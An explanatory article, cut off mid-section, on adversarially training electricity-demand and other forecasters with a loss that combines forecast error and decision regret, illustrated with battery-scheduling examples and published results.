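# Adversarial training of predictive models with a combined prediction and decision loss

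## From a corrupted input to a costly decision

Adversarial training with a combined prediction and decision loss is a method for fitting predictive models whose forecasts are used to make decisions. For example, grid operators schedule generators using a forecast of electricity demand, and a self-driving car plans a lane change using a forecast of where a neighbouring car will be in a few seconds. Anyone who can tamper with the data behind such a forecast can make the decision expensive or dangerous without touching the controls. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly alters the model's inputs to do as much damage as it can, and the training algorithm adjusts the model after each attack to reduce the damage. The damage is the sum of the prediction loss, which measures the forecast's error, and the decision loss, which measures how expensive or dangerous the resulting decision is.

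### The battery operator

*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) describes an operator who must decide each hour how much to charge a battery that serves an uncertain demand for electricity. The operator wants to keep the battery near half full, which makes it easier to move between markets, and to charge and discharge it gently, because hard use wears it out.

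The operator's day runs through a short chain. An input x (recent demand, temperatures, the day of the week) goes into a predictor f with parameters θ, which returns a demand forecast ŷ. A solver then finds the charging plan u that would be cheapest if the forecast were true. Then the real demand y arrives, and the operator pays for the plan at the real demand:

x → ŷ = f_θ(x) → u(ŷ) = the plan that minimises J(u, ŷ) → J(u(ŷ), y)

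Operations researchers call this arrangement "predict-then-optimise". Three measures of how well it went matter from here on. The *prediction loss* is the distance between forecast and truth, usually the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖². The *decision cost* is J(u(ŷ), y), the last item in the chain. The *regret* is the part of that cost which a perfect forecast would have saved:

regret = J(u(ŷ), y) − J(u(y), y)

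Regret cannot be negative, since u(y) is by definition the lowest-cost plan for the real demand. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Decision-Focused Learning*, that training a model on regret is equivalent to training it on decision cost, because the subtracted term does not depend on the model. Liu (2026) writes in a tutorial, *Decision-Focused Learning*, that this equivalence fails when the true costs are only partly observable, or when an adversary picks them in response to the decision. An attacker who alters only x leaves y unchanged, so raising the cost is still equivalent to raising the regret.

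### A better forecast, a worse plan

A more accurate forecast often gives a cheaper plan, but it can fail to do so even in a simple example with one battery and a two-hour day.

Let b be the battery's shortfall below half charge. It starts at zero, grows with demand and shrinks with charging, so b₁ = y₁ − u₁ after the first hour and b₂ = b₁ + y₂ − u₂ after the second. The operator fixes both charges in advance and pays b₁² + b₂² + u₁² + u₂², which is the cost that Li and colleagues use in their experiments, cut down to two hours. Real demand is 2 units in each hour. Compare two wrong forecasts with the right one:

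| Forecast | Squared error | Charging plan | Decision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), correct | 0 | (1.6, 1.2) | 5.6 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | (2.2, 1.4) | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (2.0, 1.0) | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The forecast (3, 1) is wrong in both hours and has twice the squared error of (3, 2), but its regret is less than a third as large. This is because its two errors cancel in the day's total demand, and a battery can carry energy from one hour to the next.

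Forecast error is less closely tied to regret when the decision is a choice between a few options. Mandi and colleagues use a knapsack with room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The items could represent two hours in which a battery could sell its only charge. A forecast of (2.5, 2) is wrong by 1 for the second item only, but it leads to the wrong choice and a regret of 0.5. Regret is zero with a forecast of (1.5, 4), which is wrong by 1 for both items but still picks the better one. It would remain zero even if the forecast for the better item rose to 400.

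Liu makes the same point with a fitted line. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a feature such as the weather. The choice depends only on where the predicted cost of the second road crosses 1. The true crossing is at a feature value near 1, but the least-squares line puts it at about 4. Another line puts the crossing in the right place even though it fits the data far worse overall.

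*Decision-focused learning* trains a model to reduce the cost of the resulting decision rather than the error of its forecast. During training, it runs the forecast through the solver, measures the cost of the resulting plan, and adjusts θ to lower that cost. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, tested this on more than eight years of real grid data. Their operator schedules generation for the next 24 hours, with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortage but only 0.5 per unit of excess. The network trained on scheduling cost made less accurate forecasts than the one trained on squared error, but its scheduling cost was 38.6% lower. On a second task, in which a battery operator buys and sells electricity based on a price forecast, the decision-trained network also did better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

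Liu (2026) similarly reports that training on decisions can outperform ordinary training when the model class is too simple to contain the true relationship, but that it can learn less efficiently when the class does contain it. This is because many different forecasts lead to the same plan, so the solver discards much of the information in the data. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) repeats the criticism that squared error can miss the unequal consequences of forecasting too much and too little. It also mentions that operators in the California grid may deliberately adjust load forecasts to get a more workable schedule, such as one with more capacity to ramp generation up, which is a manual form of decision-focused forecasting.

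### Two ways to poison an input

The forecast errors so far have been unintentional, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. People use "poisoned input" for two different attacks, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates in its taxonomy by the stage at which the attacker acts.

In a *prediction-time attack*, also called evasion, the attacker alters tomorrow's temperature forecast or the recent demand readings before they reach the trained model. The model's prediction is then wrong, and the operator charges the battery badly. The attack doesn't change the parameters θ, so the attacker has to tamper with the inputs again to cause trouble the next day.

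*Training-data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes records in the archive from which the operator fits the model. This corrupts the parameters θ, so the model can produce distorted forecasts even from clean inputs. According to NIST, an attacker at this stage may control a share of the training data, the labels (for the battery, the recorded demands), the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. A *backdoor* attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then shows the same pattern to the finished model to trigger the error. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in forecasters that guide the operation of local electricity networks.

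Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most send queries and read the answers. The black-box assumption is more practical, because most real attackers lack full knowledge. For example, in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), the attacker can query a load forecaster without knowing its algorithm or parameters, and tries to push the forecast away from a reference value. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they are the hardest test of a defence.

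Li and colleagues place their attacker at another point in the chain, between the predictor and the solver, where it changes the forecast itself. Retraining the predictor would not help, because the tampering happens after the predictor has produced the forecast. The experiment is still useful here because it isolates how much a given change in the forecast can worsen the decision.

### The perturbation budget

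An attacker who could write anything into the input could produce any forecast the model is capable of, but would be caught. Analyses therefore set a hard limit ε, called the *perturbation budget*, on the size of the perturbation δ that the attacker adds to the input x, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the limit applies to the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), the attacker can shift every reading by up to ε. If it applies to the Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the attacker can shift one hour's reading by up to ε or make smaller changes to many.

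For a load forecaster, a natural limit on the attacker's changes is a few degrees of temperature. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), an attacker may move the temperature inputs by at most 1°F or 5°F. At 5°F, the forecast for the Swiss grid is off by more than 1,200 MW, while the temperature curve still looks much the same. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) traces the effect of such an attack on generator schedules and operating costs. Small perturbations mostly cause some extra generator start-ups. With larger ones, the operator sometimes arrives at a totally different schedule, and on some days the added cost reaches four to five times the normal hourly cost of running the system. In a ten-week test that allowed changes of up to 4°F, two versions of the attack forced the operator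 to cut customers off (load shedding) on 27% and 31% of the days.

Li and colleagues measured the same relation for their battery, using demand data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. With Euclidean budgets of 2, 7 and 20, spread over 120 hours, the attack raised the operator's cost by 85%, 1,000% and 8,500% on average, so a tenfold larger budget led to a hundredfold larger increase. Random noise of the same size did significantly less harm. The percentages depend on a very simple battery model and are not estimates for a real plant, but the gap between noise and a deliberate attack carries over.

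An attack can stay within the budget ε and still be easy to detect, so a budget that ignores physical limits on the inputs overstates what an attacker can do. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) attacks a model that forecasts electricity prices, mainly through its solar and wind inputs. One of the two attacks tends to push the solar input below zero. Solar panels do not produce negative power, so a simple filter can in some cases remove a large part of the perturbation.

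### What ordinary adversarial training leaves out

The standard defence against prediction-time attacks comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a game between an attacker and a model, a form that they trace back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the notation of the battery:

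min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

In the *inner problem*, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation δᵢ of each training example i that makes the loss L as large as possible. The *outer problem* is to choose model parameters θ that keep these worst-case losses small. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels.

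Adversarial training is appealing because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted perturbation can do much harm, whichever method the attacker uses to find it. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is only as good as the search for the worst perturbation. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs. In 2025 NIST still counted adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, and still listed lower accuracy as a drawback.

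The guarantee depends entirely on the choice of the loss L. Squared error is the obvious choice for a forecaster, but with it the game protects the forecast and not necessarily the battery operator.

An attacker may have just enough budget to produce either of the two wrong forecasts in the table. One who maximises squared error picks (3, 1), which costs the operator 0.4, while one who wants to hurt the operator picks (3, 2), which costs 1.4. Ordinary adversarial training uses the first kind of attacker, so it trains the model on the less harmful attack. The outer problem has the same defect, since it counts all errors of equal size as equally bad. In the two-hour battery, errors of equal size can differ in regret by a factor of about 18, depending on how they are distributed across the two hours.

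The price-forecasting attacks of 2026 suggest that this applies beyond the toy example. One attack causes forecast errors two to three times as large as the other's, but it can do so by shifting the whole day's price profile up or down. A uniform shift doesn't change which hours are cheap and which are expensive, so a battery that buys in the cheap hours and sells in the expensive ones would make much the same trades.

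In the two-hour battery, regret never exceeds about 1.9 times the squared error, so the ordinary method would also protect the operator if it could reduce worst-case error almost to zero. Real forecasting models keep some error under attack, however, and training determines where that error remains. Training on squared error alone does not favor leaving it where it costs the operator least.

In *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022) criticised work on robust machine learning for ignoring the effect on control. They kept the game between forecaster and adversary, but added the extra cost of acting on a wrong forecast to the single objective that the forecaster minimises and the adversary maximises.

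## The combined loss and its gradient

The objective in the game of Agarwal and colleagues has three terms. One of them charges the attacker for the size of its perturbation. The other two score the forecast, and together they make up the *combined loss* for a single training example:

combined loss = J(u(ŷ), y) − J(u(y), y) + λ_f ‖ŷ − y‖²

The difference between the two costs is the regret. The designer chooses the *prediction weight* λ_f, which multiplies the squared forecast error in the combined loss. At λ_f = 0 only the regret counts, and at very large λ_f training is almost the same as with ordinary squared error. If the regret is in dollars and the load in megawatts, λ_f is in dollars per squared megawatt, so a good value for one grid does not indicate a good value for another.

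The combined loss predates its use in adversarial training. Cheng, Pavone and colleagues (2021) used it in *Data Sharing and Compression for Cooperative Networked Control* to compress the forecasts that a network operator sends to, for example, a taxi company. They cared mainly about regret and included the prediction term as an option so that a designer could follow a forecast's trends and find out what had gone wrong. Donti and colleagues (2017) had noted that practitioners typically want a weighted mix of the prediction and decision goals. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, suggested adding a least-squares term to correct the odd-looking forecasts that regret alone can produce.

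The loss needs to use the cost at the real demand. Elmachtoub and Grigas mention a 2013 method that adds prediction error to the cost at the *predicted* values. A forecaster can lower that cost just by predicting low demand. In the two-hour battery problem, a forecast of zero demand leads to a plan with a predicted cost of zero, however much electricity customers then use.

### Regret as a weighted squared error

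For the battery, regret has an exact formula. Li and colleagues derive it, following Cheng and colleagues, for problems in which the state changes linearly, the cost is quadratic and no limit on the decision binds. Let b_t be the battery's shortfall, u_t the charge and y_t the demand:

b_{t+1} = A b_t + B u_t + C y_t

J = Σ b_tᵀ Q b_t + Σ u_tᵀ R u_t

Q and R are positive definite, which means that every shortfall and every charge costs something. The derivation takes four steps.

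1. Unroll the dynamics. Every b_t is a linear function of the starting state, the charges and the demands. Substituting this into J gives a quadratic function of the whole plan u: J(u, y) = uᵀK u + 2(k₀ + L y)ᵀu + terms without u. The matrix K is the curvature of the cost, L describes how demand interacts with charging, and k₀ depends on the starting state.
2. Set the derivative to zero. The best plan for the real demand is u(y) = −K⁻¹(k₀ + L y). The operator has only the forecast, and so chooses u(ŷ) = −K⁻¹(k₀ + L ŷ).
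3. Subtract one plan from the other. With e = ŷ − y for the forecast error, the error in the plan is −K⁻¹L e.
4. Price the error in the plan. Because u(y) sits at the bottom of a quadratic bowl, moving away from it by d costs exactly dᵀK d more.

Putting the third step into the fourth gives

regret = eᵀΨe, with Ψ = LᵀK⁻¹L

The starting state and the real demand have both dropped out, so the regret depends only on the error. For the two-hour battery (with semicolons between the rows of a matrix), K = [3, 1; 1, 2], L = −[2, 1; 1, 1] and Ψ = [1.4, 0.8; 0.8, 0.6]. Written out:

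regret = 1.4 e₁² + 1.6 e₁e₂ + 0.6 e₂²

The forecast (3, 2) has error (1, 0) and regret 1.4. The forecast (3, 1) has error (1, −1) and regret 1.4 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.4. Both regrets match the earlier table. The middle term is negative when the two errors have opposite signs because the battery can carry energy from one hour to the next. The first hour has the larger weight because a shortfall in that hour lasts into the second.

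Adding the prediction term only changes the matrix:

combined loss = eᵀ(Ψ + λ_f I)e

A simpler Ψ makes the effect of λ_f easier to see. Suppose an operator has to match demand in two separate hours, and a mismatch in the first hour costs nine times as much as the same mismatch in the second. Then Ψ = diag(9, 1). Compare an error of 1 in the expensive hour with an error of 2 in the cheap hour. The combined losses are 9 + λ_f and 4 + 4λ_f:

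| λ_f | Error (1, 0) | Error (0, 2) | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | (0, 2) |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | (0, 2) |
| 5/3 | 10.67 | 10.67 | tie |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | (1, 0) |

When λ_f is below 5/3, the loss is lower for the larger error, which occurs in the hour where it does less harm. Above that value, the loss is lower for the smaller error, even though this error costs the operator more than twice as much. In the two-hour battery, the ranking of (3, 2) and (3, 1) reverses at λ_f = 1.

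The prediction weight λ_f adds the same amount to the penalty on errors in every direction, so it reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties but never brings it to 1. With Ψ = diag(9, 1), this ratio is 9 at λ_f = 0, 5 at λ_f = 1 and 3 at λ_f = 3. An attacker with a fixed budget for changing the forecast would push it in the direction with the largest penalty.

The weight λ_f matters only when the model cannot output the average demand for each input, whether because the model is too simple, there is too little data or someone is tampering with the inputs. If the model can output that average, doing so minimises the expected quadratic loss at any positive λ_f.

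### Errors that cost nothing

Some errors have no effect on the plan. Suppose one battery serves two buildings, so only their total demand matters. A forecast that is 100 units too high for one building and 100 too low for the other still leads to the right plan. Ψ is then *singular*, which means eᵀΨe is zero for some nonzero errors e. This always happens when there are fewer decisions than quantities to forecast.

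Training on regret alone does not constrain such errors, so the forecasts for the two buildings can drift apart without limit while the training loss stays at zero. Any positive λ_f prevents this, because the combined loss is then at least λ_f‖e‖². In matrix terms, Ψ + λ_f I is positive definite even when Ψ is not.

Cheng and colleagues saw the problem in 2021 when they trained networks on three tasks with real data: climate control in a factory, taxi dispatch, and charging eight batteries to serve electricity demand. Each network had to compress its forecast into a few numbers before sending it to the controller. With λ_f = 0, the networks came within 5% of the lowest possible cost while sending only four numbers for the factory, four for the taxis, and two for the batteries, whose full forecast had 192 values. With messages of the same length, networks trained on squared error led to costs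 at least 25% higher. But in the battery task, the λ_f = 0 network's forecasts had much larger errors than the alternatives.

At λ_f = 1 the networks needed slightly longer messages and gave reasonable forecasts. Squared-error training spread the error roughly evenly over the forecast period, while the combined loss made the forecast much more accurate for the near future. The near future matters most because the controller carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one. The design favours the decision term, though, since heavy compression guarantees that a lot of error remains.

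### From the cost back to the predictor

Training adjusts the parameters θ by following the gradient of the loss. The prediction term is easy to differentiate. The regret is harder, because the forecast affects it only through the solver. One training example goes through these steps:

1. The predictor computes ŷ, and the solver finds the plan u(ŷ).
2. The training program computes how the cost at the *real* demand would change if the plan changed, ∇_u J(u(ŷ), y).
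3. It computes how the plan would change if the forecast changed, ∂u/∂ŷ.
4. It multiplies the two, adds the gradient of the prediction term, and passes the result back through the network to θ.

In one line:

∇_θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ)ᵀ [ (∂u/∂ŷ)ᵀ ∇_u J(u(ŷ), y) + 2λ_f (ŷ − y) ]

Only the third step is unusual. The program differentiates the *optimality conditions*, the equations that every best plan satisfies. This takes less computation than nudging each forecast value and solving the problem again, which would need one extra solve per value. In the battery problem without limits, the condition is K u + k₀ + L ŷ = 0. If the forecast changes by dŷ, the plan must change by some du that keeps the equation true. So K du + L dŷ = 0, which gives du = −K⁻¹L dŷ regardless of how the solver found the plan.

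With this result, the gradient with respect to the forecast is 2(Ψ + λ_f I)e. For the forecast (3, 1), the regret part is (1.2, 0.4). Both components are positive, so a training step on the regret alone would lower both forecasts. It would lower the second even though it is already too low, because a lower second forecast would offset more of the excess from the first hour. The prediction part is λ_f(2, −2), which pushes the second forecast up towards the truth. When λ_f exceeds 0.2, this part is larger than the regret part for the second forecast, so a step on the combined loss raises that forecast.

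Real problems have limits on the decision, so their optimality conditions are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Under these conditions, each limit has a multiplier that is zero unless the limit binds, and no small permitted change to the decision would lower the objective. Donti and colleagues differentiate these conditions to get a system of linear equations, whose solution shows how the decision and the multipliers change with the forecast.

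For example, suppose the battery can charge by at most 2 units in the first hour. The forecast (3, 2) would otherwise lead to a first charge of 2.2, so the plan becomes (2, 1.5). A small change in the forecast now leaves the first charge at 2 and moves the second by half the change in total forecast demand. At the real demand (2, 2), extra charge in the second hour raises the cost at a rate of 2 per unit, so the regret gradient is (1, 1), compared with (2.8, 1.6) without the limit. The derivative doesn't exist exactly where the limit starts to bind, because the plan has a kink there.

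Software can automate most of this differentiation. Agarwal and colleagues used CvxpyLayers, a library that differentiates convex optimisation problems, to train both the forecaster and the attacker through the controller. Donti and colleagues used a non-quadratic cost function, so they solved a sequence of quadratic approximations and differentiated the last one.

### Reweighting instead of adding

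There is a way to use regret without differentiating the solver. Keep the squared error, but multiply each example's error by the regret r that its current forecast causes:

reweighted loss = Σᵢ rᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The program recomputes the weights from time to time and treats them as constants in between. It needs the value of the regret but not its gradient, so the method also works for problems where that gradient is useless.

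The drawback of reweighting is that its gradient, 2rᵢeᵢ, always points along the forecast error. Reweighting can make one day count for more than another, but it can't teach the model that an error in one hour offsets an error in the next. For the forecast (3, 1), the gradient is (0.8, −0.8), so a descent step raises the second forecast, whereas a step along the regret gradient would lower it. Reweighting also gives no weight to an example with no regret, however bad its forecast is, so it doesn't solve the two-building problem.

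The program could weight each hour separately instead of each day, but Donti and colleagues point out that this requires each decision point to have a cost that doesn't depend on the others. A generator schedule meets this requirement because each hour has its own shortage or excess, but a battery schedule doesn't, because the battery's charge in the first hour affects the cost of the second.

Their 2017 generator-scheduling experiment also tested reweighting. A network with two hidden layers predicted the next day's hourly load from the past day's load and temperature, the temperature forecast and the calendar. They trained it on seven years of data and tested it on the following 1.75 years. The scheduling problem included penalties for shortage and excess and a limit on how fast output could change. They ran each method ten times. The network trained on scheduling cost beat plain squared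 error by 38.6% but reweighted squared error by only 8.6%, though the reweighted network's performance varied greatly between runs.

Together, these figures imply that reweighting alone cut the cost by about 33%, most of the total improvement, without using any derivatives of the solver. Adding those derivatives reduced the cost further and made the results more consistent.

The squared-error network was also a reasonable baseline, because its solver accounted for the penalties and for forecast errors, which were modeled as normally distributed with constant variance. Donti and colleagues knew that real load does not behave this way. Training on cost let the network shift its forecasts to compensate for the wrong assumption, which probably explains part of the gain.

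A second experiment, on synthetic data, supports this reading. In it, a company orders stock to meet uncertain demand, and the experimenters know the true demand distribution. Ordinary likelihood training did best when the true and fitted models were both linear. Training on cost did better in the other three combinations of linear and nonlinear models. The difference was largest when the true model was nonlinear and the fitted model was linear, where likelihood training did very badly and training on cost did much better.

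### When the best plan jumps

The gradient method breaks down when the cost is linear in the decision. Return to the operator who can sell a single charge in one of two hours, with true values of 2.5 and 3. Hold the forecast for the first hour at 2.5 and vary the forecast for the second. The last column of the table shows a surrogate loss called SPO+:

| Forecast for second hour | Hour chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
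|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | first | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 | second | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | second | 0 | 0 |

The regret is a step function that stays at 0.5 until the forecast reaches 2.5 and then drops to zero, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Larger linear problems behave the same way. The solver can always find a best plan at a corner of the feasible set, and each corner stays best over a range of prices. A small change in the forecast almost never changes the plan, so the gradient gives no information about how to adjust the forecast to reduce the regret.

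Adding the prediction term does not change the regret's gradient, which is still zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the combined loss is just 2λ_f e. Training with this gradient is ordinary squared-error training. An attacker that relies on the same gradient also gets no signal from the regret, which can make a fragile model look robust.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the regret with a *surrogate loss*, which is close enough to the regret to be worth minimising but has a usable slope. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and u(c) the cheapest permitted decision at costs c. The regret is cᵀu(ĉ) − cᵀu(c). For any number α, its first term equals

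(c − αĉ)ᵀu(ĉ) + αĉᵀu(ĉ)

They then make three changes, none of which can lower the total. They replace the first u(ĉ) with whichever permitted decision makes that term largest. They fix α at 2. And they replace the remaining u(ĉ) with u(c), which is permitted but may not be the cheapest at the predicted costs. The result is the SPO+ loss:

SPO+ = max over permitted u of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀu + 2ĉᵀu(c) − cᵀu(c)

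This loss is never below the regret. It is convex in the predicted costs, so any local minimum over those costs is also a global minimum. The loss has kinks where no gradient exists, so training uses a subgradient, such as 2(u(c) − u(2ĉ − c)). Computing this subgradient requires solving the decision problem at the shifted costs 2ĉ − c in every training iteration. *PyEPO* (2022), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that allowing fractional values for yes-or-no decisions during training is much faster but gives somewhat worse results.

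In the example, a forecast of (2.5, 2) gives shifted values of (2.5, 1). The first hour has the higher shifted value, so the training step lowers its forecast and raises the forecast for the second hour. If the first forecast is held at 2.5, the operator makes the right choice once the second reaches 2.6, but the gradient stays nonzero until the second reaches 2.75, where the predicted gap between the hours is half the true gap. Training on SPO+ therefore leaves a safety margin around the right decision. With only two options, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers.

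Minimising an upper bound on regret is useful only if it also lowers the regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with full knowledge of the data distribution and no restriction on the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the true costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this to finite data, with bounds under which a small excess in SPO+ loss implies a small excess in regret. Electricity prices have sudden spikes, so the symmetry condition is doubtful in the markets where a battery operator would use the method. SPO+ is nevertheless among the most widely used surrogates for linear problems, according to *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025).

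SPO+ still needs the prediction term. In the last row of the table, a forecast of 400 for an hour worth 3 has zero SPO+ loss. Replacing the regret with SPO+ gives a useful slope for the decision, but only λ_f keeps the forecast near a realistic price.

### The part of the error that reaches the decision

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, worked out exactly which part of a forecast error affects the regret gradient. In their setting, the solver minimises φ(u) + ĉᵀu under linear limits, where φ is a known, curved cost and ĉ is the predicted part. Let H be the curvature of φ, and let G be the matrix with one row for each binding limit. Then the gradient of regret with respect to the predicted costs is

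P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Gᵀ(GH⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹GH⁻¹

The matrix P shrinks the forecast error in directions where the cost curves steeply, because the plan barely moves there, and removes any part of the error that pushes the plan straight against a binding limit. The remaining error lies in the *tangent space*, the set of directions in which the plan can move while staying on its binding limits. The gradient of squared error is proportional to the whole error, so training on regret amounts to squared-error training without the part of the error that doesn't affect the plan.

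Suppose an operator has to buy a fixed total amount of energy over two hours, and φ is half the sum of the squared purchases. The price forecasts are too high by 3 in the first hour and by 1 in the second. This error is the sum of a common shift, (2, 2), and a difference, (1, −1). The common shift does not change the plan, because the operator has to buy the same total anyway. The regret gradient is therefore (1, −1).

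The result holds only while the same limits bind, φ curves in every direction, no binding limit is redundant, and every binding limit has a positive Lagrange multiplier. A large error can change which limits bind, and an error in a direction that the formula filters out may then matter.

Lee and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called PEAR. It solves the decision problem once, identifies which limits bind, and then solves a small linear system with one equation per binding limit. Linear problems have no curvature, so PEAR adds a small quadratic term to their objective. The gradient can still be weak over large regions, so PEAR also adds back some of the error it filtered out. This works somewhat like a prediction term that applies only to errors that don't affect the plan. But PEAR scales the added part to the length of the regret gradient, so unlike the λ_f term, it disappears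 when that gradient is zero.

They tested PEAR on choosing the shortest route through a 5 × 5 grid, using a linear model to predict the cost of 40 road segments. The true relationship was a polynomial, and a higher degree made the linear model a worse fit. Regret, as a percentage of the best possible cost, was:

| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.135 | 15.4 |
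| SPO+ | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 4.2 |

The choice of loss has little effect unless the model fits poorly, in which case the effect is large. The stock-ordering experiment of 2017 showed a similar pattern. The difference between PEAR and SPO+ is well within the variation across the five runs.

The result was weaker on real data. On a portfolio task with large US stocks from 2010 to 2024, regret was 90.8% with squared error, about 87% to 88% with two existing libraries that differentiate through the solver, and 85.4% with PEAR. PEAR's regret varied by about 7 percentage points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. PEAR trained in about 122 seconds, faster than the two libraries at 148 and 322 seconds but slower than squared error at 33 seconds.

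Lee and colleagues also changed the constraints after training. When they swapped the start and destination in the route problem, the existing decision-trained models did much worse, and the squared-error model held up best. The researchers suggest that the decision-trained models had memorised good routes instead of learning the cost of each road. The squared-error model also held up best when the portfolio was allowed to bet against stocks. It did worse in a knapsack problem with reduced capacity, where the ranking of the items matters more than their exact values.

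A forecaster trained only on regret is thus tied to the decision problem it was trained for. If no good route used a road during training, the predicted cost of that road may be far off, and the error shows only when the route has to change. A positive λ_f trains the model to predict that road's cost too. However, these tests compared squared error with decision-trained models, so they don't measure how much protection a given λ_f would provide.

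## How an attacker raises the combined loss

In the inner problem of adversarial training, the attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation δ while the parameters θ stay fixed. This problem has an exact solution for the battery without binding limits, where regret is eᵀΨe.

### The worst direction

Suppose the forecast would have been correct, and the attacker can add to it any δ of Euclidean length up to ε. The forecast error is then δ itself, so the attacker looks for the largest possible δᵀΨδ. Li and colleagues prove that the best choice is

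δ = ±ε v₁, which adds ε²λ₁ to the operator's cost

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Ψ and v₁ is the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The attacker uses the whole budget, so δ lies on a sphere of radius ε. At the best point on that sphere, no small move along the sphere raises the regret, so the gradient of the regret, 2Ψδ, must point along δ, which makes δ an eigenvector. The regret along an eigenvector is ε² times its eigenvalue, so the attacker picks the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, v₁.

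In the two-hour battery, λ₁ is about 1.89 and v₁ is about (0.85, 0.53). With a budget of 1, the attacker overstates demand by 0.85 in the first hour and 0.53 in the second, or understates it by the same amounts. The least harmful error of equal length is (0.53, −0.85), which causes a regret of only 0.11 because its two parts nearly offset each other in the battery.

The perturbation doesn't depend on the real demand or the starting charge, so an attacker who knows how the battery behaves and what the operator pays for can prepare it in advance.

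The prediction term does not change the direction of this attack. Adding λ_f I to Ψ raises every eigenvalue by λ_f and keeps the same eigenvectors, so the worst perturbation is still ±εv₁ and the combined loss rises by ε²(λ₁ + λ_f). But if the forecast already has an error e₀, one sign adds to e₀ while the other partly cancels it, and the worst direction can change with λ_f.

### The battery experiment

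Li and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic 50-step series and on 120-hour horizons of hourly electricity consumption from 2015 for American Electric Power, a utility in the PJM area. The baseline controller planned from the uncorrupted series, which amounts to a perfect forecast. For comparison, they corrupted the series with random noise under the same budget as the attack.

The added loss grows with ε², which explains why a tenfold larger budget took the increase on the PJM data from 85% to 8,500%. For a battery with the paper's settings and no binding limits, the largest eigenvalue of Ψ, λ₁, is about 5,900, and the average eigenvalue is about 60. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it adds ε² times the average eigenvalue. The deliberate attack should therefore add about a hundred times as much loss as random noise of the same length.

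The worst perturbation for this battery is a slow drift. Its errors all have the same sign, so they accumulate in the battery instead of cancelling. They are largest in the first hour and shrink towards the end. The calculation assumes the operator fixes all 120 charges in advance. An operator who checked the battery and replanned every hour would notice the growing shortfall and correct at least part of it, so the 8,500% figure probably overstates the danger to a real plant.

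### Attacking through the forecaster

An attacker who alters the input x rather than the forecast has to work through the forecaster. Take a linear forecaster, ŷ = Wx plus a constant. A perturbation δ of the input changes the forecast by Wδ, so if the forecast would have been correct, the combined loss is

δᵀMδ, with M = Wᵀ(Ψ + λ_f I)W

The worst direction is now the leading eigenvector of M. It depends on which inputs most affect the forecast and which errors add the most loss, and it can change with λ_f.

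For the operator with Ψ = diag(9, 1), errors are more expensive in the first hour. Suppose each hour's forecast depends only on its own input, and the second forecast reacts twice as strongly, so W = diag(1, 2). An attacker with a budget of 1 can then cause an error of 1 in the first hour or 2 in the second. These are the two errors compared earlier, so the attacker switches to the second hour once λ_f exceeds 5/3.

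At λ_f = 3, the simulated attacker therefore causes a regret of 4 when it could have caused 9. A real attacker who cares only about the operator's costs would still target the expensive hour, so a large prediction weight can train the model against the wrong attack.

For a neural network, W stands for the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the input. These derivatives change as the input changes, so M describes the attack accurately only for small perturbations.

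### A hard budget or a penalty

A hard budget rules out any perturbation longer than ε. Agarwal and colleagues instead subtract λ_a‖δ‖² from the attacker's objective, where λ_a is the *attack penalty*. If the clean forecast has error e₀, the attacker maximises

(e₀ + Wδ)ᵀ(Ψ + λ_f I)(e₀ + Wδ) − λ_a‖δ‖²
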